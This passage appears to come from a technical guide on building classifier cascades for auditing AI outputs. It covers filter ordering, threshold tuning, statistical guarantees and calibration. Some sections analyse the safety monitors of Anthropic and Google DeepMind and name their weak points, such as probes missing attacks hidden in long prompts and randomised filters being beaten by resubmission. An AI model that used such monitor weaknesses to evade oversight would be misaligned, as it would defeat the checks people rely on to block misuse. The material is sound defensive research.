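A human reviewer at the end of the cascade settles every item, so the reviewer's ratio is the cost of a review. A filter with a higher ratio should come after the reviewer, when no items are left, so the auditor should drop it. This is equivalent to the break-even test. In the example, filter A is worth running only if a review costs more than 5.

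The order matters most when the ratios are far apart. If a review costs 100 in the example, the 8% of items that get past both filters add 8 to the average cost. The totals for the two orders are then 11.4 and 11.1, a difference of less than 3%. In the illustrative audit, however, running the judge before the classifier would raise the cost of the automated tiers from $600 to about $10,000.

In a one-sided cascade with fixed thresholds, the order of the automated tiers affects only the cost. A document reaches the human reviewer only if both the classifier and the judge flag it, whichever runs first. In a two-sided cascade, the first confident verdict is final, so changing the order can change the result. This is a reason to put the most accurate judge first, as Liu and colleagues did. That rarely raised the cost in their study, because the cheapest decision model was also the most accurate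 on four of the five hallucination types. On the fifth, fabricated facts, the most accurate decision model cost about five times as much as the cheapest.

### Filters that settle the same items

Real filters are rarely independent. Two classifiers trained on similar data tend to clear the same easy documents, so the second settles few of those that remain. This overlap does not affect which of two filters should go first, because the two cost formulas use only the share of the whole collection that each filter settles. With three or more filters, the overlap can cause the ratio rule to give the wrong order.

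Suppose an audit has two filters that recognise harmless shopping pages and one that recognises harmless source code:

| Filter | Cost | Items it settles | Cost divided by share settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping A | 1.0 | 60% | 1.7 |
| Shopping B | 1.2 | 58%, all of them also settled by A | 2.1 |
| Code | 1.5 | The other 40% | 3.75 |

The ratio rule puts the filters in the order shown in the table. Shopping B then checks the 40% of items that Shopping A leaves unsettled and settles none, so the average cost is 1 + 0.4 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 2.08. Running the code filter straight after Shopping A lowers the average cost to 1.6, because no items are left for Shopping B to check.

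Database researchers have studied how to order filters because checking the right condition first makes a search with several conditions run faster. According to *Algorithms for distributional and adversarial pipelined filter ordering problems*, researchers in other fields call this problem satisficing search or minimum-sum set cover. In *The pipelined set cover problem*, Munagala, Babu and colleagues (2005) treat each filter as the set of items it settles. They apply the sets one after another and discard the items that each one covers. The work a set requires is proportional to the number of items still uncovered when its turn comes. Finding the order that requires the least total work is NP-hard, so no known method can solve every large case quickly.

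The usual shortcut is a greedy method. After each filter, the auditor recalculates what share of the remaining items each unused filter would settle, divides that share by the filter's cost, and runs the filter with the highest ratio. In the example, this puts the code filter second, because Shopping B would settle none of the remaining items. *Approximation Algorithms and LP Relaxations for Scheduling Problems* (2020) gives the same rule with a weight on each item, so an auditor can prioritize items that would cost more to review.

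The greedy order costs at most four times as much as the best order, a guarantee that *A General Framework for Approximating Min Sum Ordering Problems* (2020) attributes to a 2005 result. *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010) notes that, even when every filter costs the same, no fast method can guarantee a factor below four unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

The loss is often much smaller than fourfold. Suppose three filters each take one unit of work per item. In a collection of 100 items, the first settles items 1 to 50, the second settles items 51 to 100, and the third settles items 25 to 76. The greedy method starts with the third because it settles the most items, 52. It then has to run both of the others, for a total of 100 + 48 + 24 = 172 units. Running only the first two takes 100 + 50 = 150 units.

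An audit with only a few tiers can avoid even this loss by trying every order. Eight filters have 40,320 possible orders, which a computer can compare in seconds. The auditor doesn't need trusted labels, only a random sample of items and a record of which filters settle each one. The greedy method is more useful when an audit has hundreds of keyword rules.

A sample can go out of date if the audit runs continuously, for instance on transcripts of agents whose tasks change from week to week. *Adaptive Ordering of Pipelined Stream Filters* (Babu, Motwani and colleagues, 2004) presents a version of the greedy method that reorders the filters as data arrive.

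These methods assume that the auditor has already fixed what each filter decides. *Approximation Algorithms for Cascading Prediction Models* (2018) addresses a broader problem, in which an algorithm chooses both the models, from a pool of 23 image classifiers, and the rules for accepting their answers, while keeping accuracy above a set level. The resulting cascades needed 1.5 to 2 times fewer multiplications than three of the larger models in the pool, with no loss of accuracy. In one cascade the paper examines, the earlier stages used smaller models and lower-resolution images.

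### "I don't know" cascades

Researchers who study real-time systems, such as the computers in vehicles, have developed a way to find the best order without assuming independence. They work with *IDK classifiers*, which return a class, or "I don't know" if their confidence is below a threshold. *Timely Classification of Hierarchical Classes*, by Abdelzaher, Baruah and colleagues, describes the standard model. The designer runs all n classifiers on representative data and records in a table how often each of the 2ⁿ combinations of answers and "I don't know" occurs.

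The table gives the exact average cost of any order. If K₁ runs first, K₂ second and a final classifier last, the cost is

cost of K₁ + (share that K₁ does not settle) × cost of K₂ + (share that neither settles) × cost of the final classifier

An algorithm from the same group's earlier work uses this table to find the cascade with the shortest average running time, and can also guarantee that every item finishes before a deadline. The table doubles with each new classifier, reaching 1,024 rows for ten, but Abdelzaher and colleagues argue that practical cascades are short enough for this not to matter.

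One of their examples shows how dependence can change the break-even test. A system has to identify car models, and two-thirds of the cars are SUVs. A first classifier takes 10 units of time to separate SUVs from coupés, and a specialist then takes 20 units to name the model of an SUV or 50 for a coupé, so the average is 40 units per car. The designer considers adding a general classifier at the front that settles half of all the cars, all of them SUVs. Because an SUV otherwise takes only 30 units, this classifier saves an average of 15 units per car, rather than the 20 suggested by the overall average. If it takes 18 units to run on each car, it makes the system slower.

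A classifier that clears mostly short transcripts has the same weakness in an audit. Auditors should compare its price with the share of transcripts it settles multiplied by the judge's average cost on those transcripts.

The best next tier can depend on which earlier tier gave the answer. In another of their examples, a camera-based classifier can recognise a coupé by day and a sound-based one can recognise it by night. If the camera-based classifier recognised the car, it is probably daytime, so a camera-based specialist is the better choice for identifying the car's model. An audit could likewise send documents flagged by a chemistry filter to one judge and documents flagged by a malware filter to another, instead of passing everything through both.

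The model measures only time, on the assumption that each classifier's threshold keeps its answers accurate enough and still works on new data.

### A measured two-stage design

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade that Anthropic built to stop its models from helping users make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The first classifier checks every exchange between a user and the model and escalates suspicious ones, about 10% of the traffic, to a second, more accurate classifier that costs about three times as much to run.

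By the cost formula, the cascade should cost 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much as the second classifier alone, a saving of about 2.3-fold. The first tier would account for 77% of the total, which matches the share in the paper. When the final tier is a model only three times as expensive as the first, most of the money goes on the first tier, whereas in an audit that ends with human review, most of it goes on the final tier.

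The paper reports a larger saving, 5.4-fold, because its baseline is older. The table shows the paper's figures for each system's compute use and the share of real user traffic it refused.

| System | Computing cost (previous system = 100) | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Previous system, with separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
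| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final cascade, with a probe as its first stage | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The 5.4-fold saving, from 150 to 27.8, is only partly due to the cascade, because Cunningham and colleagues also used newer models and ran the cascade more efficiently. They report that the updated second classifier alone gave a threefold saving, to about 50 on this scale. The cascade therefore accounts for the drop from 50 to 27.8, or about 1.8-fold, which is somewhat less than the 2.3-fold that the formula predicts. Rounding in the published figures or longer-than-average escalated exchanges could explain the gap.

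The 40-fold reduction in the paper's abstract is the drop from 150 to 3.5. The final system replaces the first classifier with a *linear probe*, a simple formula applied to numbers that the protected model already computes while writing its response. The probe adds almost no computation and escalates about 5.5% of the traffic. A screen that adds so little passes the break-even test even if it settles only a tiny share of the items, but it is available only when a model is already processing them.

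The refusal rate is a rough measure of false alarms, assuming that nearly all of the traffic is harmless. The cascade refused 0.036% of traffic and the single classifier refused 0.038%, so adding the first stage did not increase refusals. The paper compares the final system's rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported for an earlier published version, but 0.05% is slightly higher than the rate for the plain two-stage cascade.

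### Tiers that make the same mistakes

A cheaper cascade does not necessarily give better verdicts. Suppose a two-sided cascade keeps the first tier's confident verdicts and sends the rest to a second tier. Compared with using the second tier for everything, its accuracy changes by

(share of items kept that only tier 1 gets right) − (share of items kept that only tier 2 gets right)

where both shares are out of all the items. If the two tiers are wrong about the same items, both terms are small and the cascade saves money without improving accuracy.

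*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found this pattern on nine sets of work that people had graded, including essays, chemistry answers and chatbot replies. The study compared the decision model Jev with three low-priced language-model judges. From each of the seven sets with graded scales, the researchers took the 12 verdicts on which Jev was most confidently wrong. The language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96%. If their errors had been independent of Jev's, they would have done so about 50% of the time, an estimate based on how often each judge gave that wrong answer to other work with the same criterion and human grade.

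A confidence-based cascade will keep these errors, and sending them to the language models would have corrected almost none of them. When the researchers chose thresholds on half of the data and tested them on the other half, cascades that started with Jev did worse than the best single judge on six of the nine sets. The largest gain was 1.5 percentage points. Even with thresholds chosen in hindsight and other settings for the language models, no cascade that deferred to the low-priced models gained more than 2.7 points.

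On seven of the nine sets, a cascade could match the best language-model judge for less than half the cost. That saving is useful to an auditor who already trusts the judge, but of little use to one who hopes the cascade will correct the judge's mistakes.

Some of the shared errors may be reasonable disagreements with the graders. On the sets that several people had graded, the graders disagreed with each other on 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors. The study also tested a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider. The language models repeated 86.5% of its most confident errors. Its cascades gained at most 1.7 points, partly because the Decider was already the best single judge on six of the nine sets, so the cascades often passed items to a weaker judge.

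Liu and colleagues found that the overlap between two models' errors depends heavily on the type of defect. They measured overlap as the number of responses both models got wrong divided by the number at least one got wrong. For the cheapest decision model and gpt-6-sol, the overlap was 0.13 on responses that conflicted with their source documents and 0.50 on responses that contradicted themselves. The overlap on self-contradictions was slightly higher, between 0.51 and 0.57, when the cheapest decision model was paired with each of the other decision models.

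Liu and colleagues used only decision models in their cascades. On factual contradictions, fabricated facts and conflicts with source documents, the best cascades improved on their strongest member by 1.9 to 3.3 points, at 1–3% of gpt-6-sol's cost. On self-contradictions, deferring always lowered balanced accuracy. The first model scored 73.3% and the next two scored 69.0% and 67.0%, so deferring passed cases to weaker models that often made the same mistakes. Liu and colleagues did not test a cascade that deferred to gpt-6-sol, which scored 77.1%, so a stronger second tier might still help.

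The best number of tiers also varied with the type of defect. The best cascade for detecting conflicts with source documents never used its third model, while in the one for fabricated facts, the second model passed about half of its inputs to the third. An audit for several types of defect may therefore need a separate cascade for each.

In a one-sided audit, where shared misses do no extra harm, the tiers should differ mainly in which documents they wrongly flag, because shared false alarms reach the human reviewers. The judge in the illustrative audit repeats 2.7% of the classifier's false alarms. If it repeated 10%, reviewers would receive about 3,500 more documents and the cost of the audit would more than double. A judge that works from different evidence, such as a document's source instead of its wording, may therefore be worth a higher price.

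### The fewest costly calls a cascade can make

Before paying for a better first tier, an auditor may want to know how much it could save. *Fast LLM-Based Semantic Filtering* (Kim, Catheland and Ailamaki, 2026) proposes a lower bound on the number of calls to the expensive model. The cascade in the paper answers a yes-or-no question about every document in a collection. The expensive model's answers count as correct, and the cascade has to match a set share of them, such as 90%.

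For each document, the expensive model gives a probability p that the answer is yes. Kim and colleagues take the smaller of p and 1 − p as the lowest error rate any cheaper model could achieve on that document. A document with p = 0.98 has a minimum error rate of 2%, and one with p = 0.6 has a minimum of 40%. To find the lower bound, they sort the documents from lowest minimum error rate to highest and assign them to the cheap tier in that order until the expected errors use up the allowance. The remaining documents have to go to the expensive model.

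Suppose a collection has 1,000 documents and the target is 90%, which allows 100 errors. If 700 documents have a minimum error rate of 2%, the cheap tier can answer all of them with 14 expected errors. The other 300 have a minimum error rate of 40%, so the remaining 86 allowed errors cover 215 of them. The expensive model has to answer the last 85.

Kim and colleagues tested this on three collections of about 10,000 documents each, with 20 questions per collection and a target of 90%.

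| Collection | Lower bound on calls | Calls made by their own method |
|---|---|---|
| Medical abstracts | 109 | 2,080 |
| Government reports | 286 | 2,052 |
| Patents | 444 | 1,555 |

Much of the gap comes from setting up the cascade, so better cheap models could close only part of it. The method normally uses the expensive model to label about 7% of the documents for training and another 5% for setting the threshold, which takes about 1,200 calls. It can skip some of this labeling on easy questions, but it never did so on the government reports. Subtracting the 1,200 calls leaves about 850, which is roughly three times the lower bound instead of seven.

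The bound also depends on the expensive model's stated probabilities. If that model is overconfident, the minimum error rates are too low and so is the bound. The bound can also be too high, because it treats each answer as a random draw. If the expensive model always gives the same answer to the same document, a cheaper model could learn to copy it even on doubtful documents and might need fewer calls than the bound allows.

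An accuracy target works poorly when defects are rare. In the illustrative audit, clearing every document would meet a 90% target, so the bound would be zero calls. The same method works with a recall target if the auditor sorts the documents by their probability of being defective. For 90% recall, the first tier could clear documents, starting with the least likely to be defective, until the cleared documents contained an expected 200 of the 2,000 defects. The remaining documents would be the fewest that any first tier could defer while still meeting the target, provided the probabilities were accurate.

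## Setting the thresholds from a labelled sample

The rules so far set thresholds from probabilities and prices, so they work only if about 1% of the items given a 1% chance of a defect actually have one. With a labelled sample, the auditor can instead count the errors each threshold would have produced, so a score of 0.3 doesn't need to mean a 30% chance of a defect.

The procedure has five steps:

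1. Draw a random sample of the items under audit, get trusted labels for them and run every tier on them.
2. Try many pairs of thresholds, one for clearing and one for condemning, and count the deferred items and the errors for each pair.
3. Plot cost against error.
4. Choose a point on the plot.
5. Test the chosen pair on fresh labelled items.

Suppose a sample contains 1,000 AI-graded answers, 225 of which are graded wrongly. A classifier scores each answer, and a reviewer who makes no mistakes checks the grade of any answer the classifier defers.

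| Classifier's score | Answers | Wrong grades | Better automatic action | Errors without review | Errors per 100 reviews saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 400 | 2 | Clear | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 250 | 10 | Clear | 10 | 4 |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 150 | 45 | Clear | 45 | 30 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 120 | 90 | Condemn | 30 | 25 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 80 | 78 | Condemn | 2 | 2.5 |

The auditor can start by reviewing everything and then hand one band at a time to the classifier, beginning with the band that adds the fewest errors per review saved. This gives the best pairs of thresholds:

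| Clear below | Condemn above | Reviews | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Never | 1,000 | 0 |
| 0.1 | Never | 600 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 520 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 270 | 14 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 150 | 44 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 89 |

At $4 per review, cutting reviews from 520 to 270 saves $1,000 and adds ten errors, or $100 for each added error. Cutting them further, to 150, saves only $16 for each added error. If an error of either kind costs $50, the auditor should stop at 270 reviews.

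The error count for the chosen pair is usually a little too low, because the auditor picked it partly because chance lowered its count on this sample. The fresh items in the last step give a fair estimate.

### The Gemini probe cascade

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes a two-sided cascade developed at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The first tier is a probe on Gemini 2.5 Flash that, like the one in Anthropic's cascade, reuses the model's own computations. A Gemini model with a fixed prompt decides the requests that score between the probe's two thresholds.

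To plot a single error figure, Kramár and colleagues take a weighted average of the error rates on several test sets. They give false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, missed attacks a weight of 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions a weight of 2. The choice of weights strongly affects the thresholds. In an earlier version, missed attacks had a weight of 1, and the type of probe that the researchers later selected missed 16.7% of short attacks. With a weight of 5, it missed 8.6%. The weighted error can also be low when many attacks are missed. Gemini 2.5 Flash alone had a weighted error of 2.04% but missed between 6% and 21% of attacks, depending on the type.

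The simplest way to choose what to defer is a symmetric band, which extends equally far above and below the probe's decision threshold. Setting the two thresholds independently can work better. In the example above, the best way to get from 520 reviews to 270 is to raise the lower threshold from 0.1 to 0.3 and leave the upper one alone, which a symmetric band does not allow. Searching all the possible pairs is still fast, because clearing more low-scoring items does not affect the errors among high-scoring ones. The researchers' algorithm therefore treats the two sides separately and always makes the move that adds the least error per call saved.

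If the budget falls between two points on the plot, the auditor can randomise. With enough money for 395 reviews, the auditor could review a random half of the answers that score between 0.1 and 0.3 and expect nine errors. Kramár and colleagues show that no method using only thresholds does better than mixing neighbouring points in this way, and that the point with the lowest error never requires mixing. They warn that attackers could exploit a randomised filter by resubmitting a request until it gets through. This is less of a concern when the auditor is screening a fixed collection of documents.

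With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second tier, the cascade had its lowest weighted error when it deferred about 8% of requests, and that error was lower than for Flash alone (2.04%) or the probe alone (2.64%). The paper also reports that a cascade can beat Flash at roughly one-fiftieth of its cost, but by the cost formula, deferring 8% of requests should cost at least a twelfth as much as running Flash on everything. The one-fiftieth figure may refer to a cheaper point on the curve, or the deferred requests may have been much shorter than average, as prompt lengths varied widely and some test prompts contained over 900,000 tokens. An appendix gives a deferral rate of about 3% for the same lowest-error point, which would bring the expected cost closer to one-fiftieth but conflicts with the 8% figure.

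The evidence that the cascade is more accurate than Flash is weak. The 95% error bars on the plot are wide, and most of them overlap. The probe's bars also leave out the uncertainty due to the limited size of the test set. They reflect how much its results vary when the researchers retrain it from 100 random starting points. For the cascade, the calculation treats its error as a weighted average of the probe's and Flash's errors. Such an average can never be lower than both, yet the bars are meant to show the uncertainty in a result where the cascade's error is lower than both.

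The researchers also drew the curve by trying thresholds on the test data, so its lowest point is probably too low. They argue that this does little harm because they vary only one parameter, but choosing both thresholds freely means varying two. The cost saving is large enough to hold despite these doubts. To claim better accuracy as well, an auditor would need to fix both thresholds first and then test them on new requests.

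Their results also show why the labelled sample has to resemble the items under audit. The researchers set each probe's threshold on data that included no long prompts. One simple probe then missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of attacks hidden in long prompts. A threshold that works on short agent transcripts may fail just as badly on long ones.

### Guarantees on automatic verdicts

A test on fresh items gives the error rate for those items, and the true rate may be higher. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the highest error rate that is still reasonably consistent with the test. If the auditor checks n automatic verdicts and finds no errors, the upper bound R at 95% confidence is the solution of

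(1 − R)ⁿ = 0.05

With 200 verdicts and no errors, R, the upper bound on the error rate, is 1.5%. If the true error rate were any higher, the chance of getting 200 correct verdicts would be below 5%. When there are errors, R is the error rate at which the auditor would have a 5% chance of seeing that many or fewer. With two errors in 200 verdicts, R is 3.1%.

This bound applies to a threshold the auditor chose before looking at the labels. If the auditor tries 20 thresholds on the same sample, a bad one is more likely to look good by chance. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the allowed 5% by 20. Replacing 0.05 with 0.0025 in the formula raises the bound for 200 correct verdicts from 1.5% to 3.0%.

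An auditor can avoid this correction by testing the thresholds in a fixed order, from strictest to loosest, and stopping at the first one whose upper bound is not below the target. The auditor can end up with a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%. Each test can therefore use the full 5%, and the bound for 200 correct verdicts stays at 1.5%.

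*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) uses this kind of test for language-model judges that pick the better of two answers. The user sets a target, such as agreement with human preferences on 85% of the pairs the judges decide, and an acceptable chance of missing it, such as 10%.

The method first gives each judge a confidence score. The judge receives five examples of one person's preferences and predicts that person's choice on the new pair of answers. It does the same for four other people, and the five sets of probabilities are averaged. The answer with the highest average probability is the verdict, and that average is the judge's confidence. Confidence is low when the five simulated annotators disagree.

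Next, the method uses about 500 labelled pairs to set a confidence threshold for the cheapest judge, testing values from 0.999 downwards. Pairs below the threshold go to a stronger judge. The researchers used Mistral-7B, then GPT-3.5, then GPT-4. They set each later judge's threshold using only the labelled pairs that the earlier judges had passed on, because those represent the pairs it will receive. They also divide the acceptable chance of failure equally among the judges, so with three judges a total of 10% allows 3.3% each. If every judge meets the 85% target on its own verdicts, the whole cascade meets it. Pairs that fall below GPT-4's threshold remain undecided, and in an audit they would go to a person.

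Jung and colleagues tested the method on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, using 1,000 random splits of the data into labelled and test pairs.

| Method | Pairs decided | Splits in which agreement reached 85% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 decides every pair | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4 decides when its confidence is at least 85% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4, with the loosest threshold that met the target on the labelled pairs | 60.9% | 54.4% |
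| Cascade with tested thresholds | 63.2% | 91.0% |

A threshold that only just meets the target on the sample fails on new data almost half of the time (third row). The cascade met the target in 91% of the splits, about as often as guaranteed, and GPT-4 made only 17.5% of the cascade's decisions.

Most of the improvement from simulated annotators comes from giving the judge examples and averaging several answers, rather than from the real people's preferences in those examples. On another dataset, the average gap between GPT-4's confidence and its actual agreement with people was 0.217 with its ordinary probabilities and 0.095 with simulated annotators. When the researchers replaced the people's preferences in the examples with random ones, the gap was still only 0.113.

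The extra prompts are also expensive. With five simulated annotators, the cascade cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every pair. With a single annotator, it cost 0.66 times as much and still decided 60.9% of the pairs, so an auditor may as well start with one.

The pairs that the cascade leaves undecided are also harder for people. With a target of 90%, an average of 90% of annotators agreed with the majority on the pairs the cascade decided, compared with 82% on the undecided ones. Some of the pairs that an audit sends to reviewers will therefore have no clear answer.

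### Choosing among more than two answers

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* that the guarantee of Jung and colleagues' method fails when a judge has to pick the best of several answers. They aimed for the promised level of agreement in at least 90% of random splits. When a large Qwen model judged summaries, the method reached that level in 82% of splits with five candidates and 50% with twenty.

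Their explanation is that confidence is less informative when there are more candidates. The judge has to spread its probability over more answers, several of which may be nearly as good as the best, so a stricter threshold no longer reliably improves agreement. When the researchers compared pairs of thresholds for the same judge, the stricter one had lower agreement in 14% of pairs with five candidates and 34% with twenty.

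The researchers' fix splits the decision into two steps. The judge first ranks the candidates for each labelled item, and the researchers record the rank of the answer people preferred. They then choose a shortlist length k large enough to include the preferred answer at least 90% of the time. With 999 labelled items, they would sort the ranks from best to worst and take the 900th. If that rank is 3, the shortlist has three answers.

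The judge then picks the top-scoring answer from the shortlist, but only if it beats the runner-up by a set margin. The researchers choose this margin with the fixed-order test, using labelled items whose preferred answer made the shortlist and allowing a 10% error rate. Together, the two stages guarantee 90% × 90% = 81% agreement.

This multiplication also assumes that the shortlist is at least as reliable for the items the judge decides as for all items. The researchers' tests support this assumption, but it may not hold for a new dataset. If the judge decided only half of the items and every shortlist failure fell in that half, the shortlist's failure rate for those items would be 20%, and the guarantee would drop to 72%.

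With ten candidates, the repaired method reached 81% agreement in 90–97% of splits. The repair also worked in cascades. A sequence of two Llama models and GPT-OSS-120B met the target in 94% of splits with the repair and 68% without it. The repaired cascade decided 81% of the items, compared with 70% for GPT-OSS-120B alone.

One reason to be cautious about how badly the original method fails is that some of the published figures contradict each other. For the smallest judge on Chatbot Arena, the paper gives the original method an average agreement of 74%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points across splits. Whatever the shape of the distribution, at most about 13% of splits could then reach 81%, but the paper reports 47.6%.

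Second, the fixed-order test should still work when confidence is uninformative. A bad threshold should fail its test and end the sequence, so the judge would decide fewer items without becoming less reliable. But the guarantee fails if the auditor continues past a failed threshold and takes the loosest one that passes. Anyone using either method should check that the software stops at the first failure.

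### Guarantees on recall

A limit on the error rate among cleared items is almost useless when defects are rare. The classifier in the illustrative audit cleared 950,000 documents. If the auditor checked 200 of them and found no defects, the defect rate among all the cleared documents could still be as high as 1.5%, which would mean 14,250 missed defects. That is seven times the number in the whole collection. To limit the share of defects that a tier misses, the auditor needs a sample of known defects.

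Suppose the auditor has a random sample of 100 of the collection's defective documents, and all of them score above the classifier's threshold. The Clopper–Pearson formula gives an upper bound of 3% on the share of defects below the threshold, so recall is at least 97% at 95% confidence. The same bound holds if the auditor sets the threshold just below the lowest score in the sample. If five of the 100 score below the threshold, the lower bound on recall drops to about 90%.

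The 100 defects have to be typical of the collection. Examples from old incident reports or a keyword search may be easier to detect than the rest, and the bound would not apply to them. But finding defects by random sampling is expensive at a prevalence of 0.2%:

| Random documents labelled | Cost at $4 each | Expected defects | Guaranteed recall if all of them score above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
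| 10,000 | $40,000 | 20 | 86% |
| 25,000 | $100,000 | 50 | 94% |
| 50,000 | $200,000 | 100 | 97% |
| 150,000 | $600,000 | 300 | 99% |

A 97% guarantee would cost about 16 times as much as the audit itself.

In a one-sided cascade, the language-model judge can do most of this labelling. Running it on 50,000 random documents costs $500. If it flags 95% of the defects and 2.7% of the sound documents, reviewers have to check about 1,430 documents, for another $5,700, and would confirm about 95 defects. If all 95 score above the classifier's threshold, the classifier catches at least 96.9% of the defects the judge can detect. The classifier's misses matter only for those defects, because the judge would miss the others anyway. The auditor has to measure the judge's recall separately, on defects found by some other method.

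### Finding defects with fewer labels

Another way to save money is to focus the labelling on documents with high classifier scores. *Approximate Selection with Guarantees using Proxies* (2020) presents a method called SUPG, which draws higher-scoring items more often. It then weights each labelled item by the number of items it represents, which corrects for the uneven sampling.

The natural choice is to sample in proportion to the score, but SUPG uses the square root of the score when the target is recall. The illustrative audit shows why this can help. Suppose the classifier gives each of the 50,000 flagged documents a score of 3.6% and each of the 950,000 cleared documents a score of 0.021%, which are the actual defect rates in the two groups. With 10,000 labels, the auditor should expect these results:

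| Sampling rule | Defects found among flagged documents | Defects found among cleared documents | Cleared documents that each label represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same chance for every document | 18 | 2.0 | 100 |
| Square root of the score | 147 | 1.2 | 160 |
| Proportional to the score | 324 | 0.2 | 950 |

Proportional sampling finds the most defects but provides little information about the 200 that the classifier missed. The sample will probably include none of them, and if it includes one, the estimate of missed defects rises by 950. Square-root sampling finds seven times as many defects as uniform sampling and still includes almost 6,000 cleared documents.

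In the paper's tests with recall targets, square-root weights always did better than proportional ones, which always did better than uniform sampling. The tests used 1,000 labels for one image dataset and 10,000 for the others. SUPG's advantage over uniform sampling depends on most defects scoring near the top. If many defects have low scores, the weights still correct the estimate, but it becomes less precise.

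SUPG's guarantee relies on a normal approximation that becomes exact only as the sample grows. *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* (Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran, 2025) reports cases in which SUPG missed its target more than 75% of the time when the allowed failure rate was 10%. The approximation is especially risky when a few labelled defects with large weights determine the result.

Their own method, BARGAIN, uses bounds that hold for samples of any size and chooses which items to label as it goes. It starts with the strictest threshold and labels items above it until it can tell whether the target is met, then moves to a looser one. It stops when a threshold appears to miss the target, so it labels few items that score far below any threshold it might use. On eight datasets, BARGAIN reduced calls to the expensive model by up to 86% more than SUPG when the target was overall accuracy. When the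 target was recall, the gain was smaller, with precision up to 19% higher than SUPG's.

The smaller gain reflects a limit that Zeighami and colleagues prove: when a collection contains few defects, no method can guarantee recall and always keep precision high. A limited sample would probably miss a few defects among the low-scoring items, so the only safe response is to defer almost everything. BARGAIN therefore offers a weaker recall guarantee, designed to hold on realistic data but not in the worst case. An auditor who uses it for rare defects should also sample the cleared items after the audit.

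In both papers, an expensive model or a similar trusted source supplies the labels that count as correct. If that source is a language-model judge, a guarantee of 95% recall means finding 95% of what the judge would have flagged, and it does not cover defects the judge cannot recognise.

### Splitting the permitted loss among tiers

An auditor who needs both high recall and high precision can set the threshold for recall alone and run the expensive check on every item that passes, as *Analytical Queries for Unstructured Data* (2025) suggests. One-sided cascades already work this way, because the human reviewers remove the false alarms. With two automated tiers before the reviewers, the auditor has to decide how much recall each tier may lose.

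The tiers' recalls multiply, so small losses roughly add up. For an overall recall of 90%, the auditor could allow a loss of about 5% at each tier (0.95 × 0.95 is just over 90%), or 2% at one and 8% at the other. An equal split is simple but rarely the cheapest. The auditor should compare how much money each tier saves per defect lost. The Gemini researchers' algorithm makes the same comparison between the lower and upper thresholds.

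Suppose lowering the classifier's threshold in the illustrative audit would catch 50 more defects but send 20,000 more documents to the judge, at a cost of $200. If the judge forwarded 48 of the defects and 1% of the sound documents, reviewers would receive about 250 more documents, at a cost of $1,000. The total would be $1,200, or $25 for each extra defect found. Suppose also that raising the judge's threshold would miss 48 defects but send reviewers 600 fewer documents, saving $2,400, or $50 per defect missed. Making both changes would leave recall about the same and save roughly $1,200. Missed defects are split correctly between the two tiers when missing one more would save the same amount at either tier.

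An auditor who wants a guarantee for each tier also has to split the chance of failure between the tiers. Jung and colleagues divide it equally, so an overall 5% becomes 2.5% for each of two tiers. If all 100 known defects pass both tiers, each tier has a guaranteed recall of 96.4%, and the product is 92.9%.

Testing the two tiers together gives a better guarantee from the same number of defects. The auditor fixes both thresholds, runs 100 fresh defects through the classifier and the judge, and counts how many would reach the reviewers. If all 100 do, the guaranteed recall of the two tiers combined is 97%. If only 86 do, about as many as in the illustrative cascade, the guarantee is about 79%. The auditor cannot reuse the defects that set the thresholds, and should therefore reserve part of the labelling budget for this test from the start.

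## How poor calibration in the early tiers misdirects review

A threshold tuned on labelled items works even when the scores are wrong as probabilities. However, few audits have the budget to label enough items to tune one for every source, model and batch, so auditors usually rely on the scores instead. They calculate one threshold from prices, apply it to everything, and use the scores to predict how many reviews to book. If the first tier is poorly calibrated, any of these steps can send reviewers to the wrong items.

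### Ranking and calibration

A classifier can rank documents well but be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. Suppose one classifier gives every defective document in the illustrative audit a score of 2% and every sound one a score of 1%. It ranks the documents perfectly, since a threshold of 1.5% separates the two groups, but its probabilities are badly wrong. Another classifier gives every document a score of 0.2%. Its calibration is perfect, because 0.2% of the documents are defective, but its scores are useless for choosing which ones to review.

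AUROC measures how well a score ranks items. It is the probability that a randomly chosen defective item scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. When the score is a model's confidence in its own verdict, AUROC is the probability that a correct verdict scores higher than a wrong one.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. The auditor sorts items into bins by score, finds the gap between the average score and the observed defect rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of items. ECE is easy to misread when defects are rare. A classifier that scored every document zero would have an ECE of only 0.2% in the illustrative audit.

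*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) also notes that ECE depends on how the bins are drawn. It reviews the public reports for recent models from nine families, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and finds no calibration figures in any of them. Auditors who use such models as judges will usually have to measure calibration themselves.

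### Why a tuned threshold survives

Suppose g is a strictly increasing function that turns raw scores into recalibrated ones, so a higher raw score always gives a higher recalibrated score. For any item with score s and any threshold t,

s > t exactly when g(s) > g(t)

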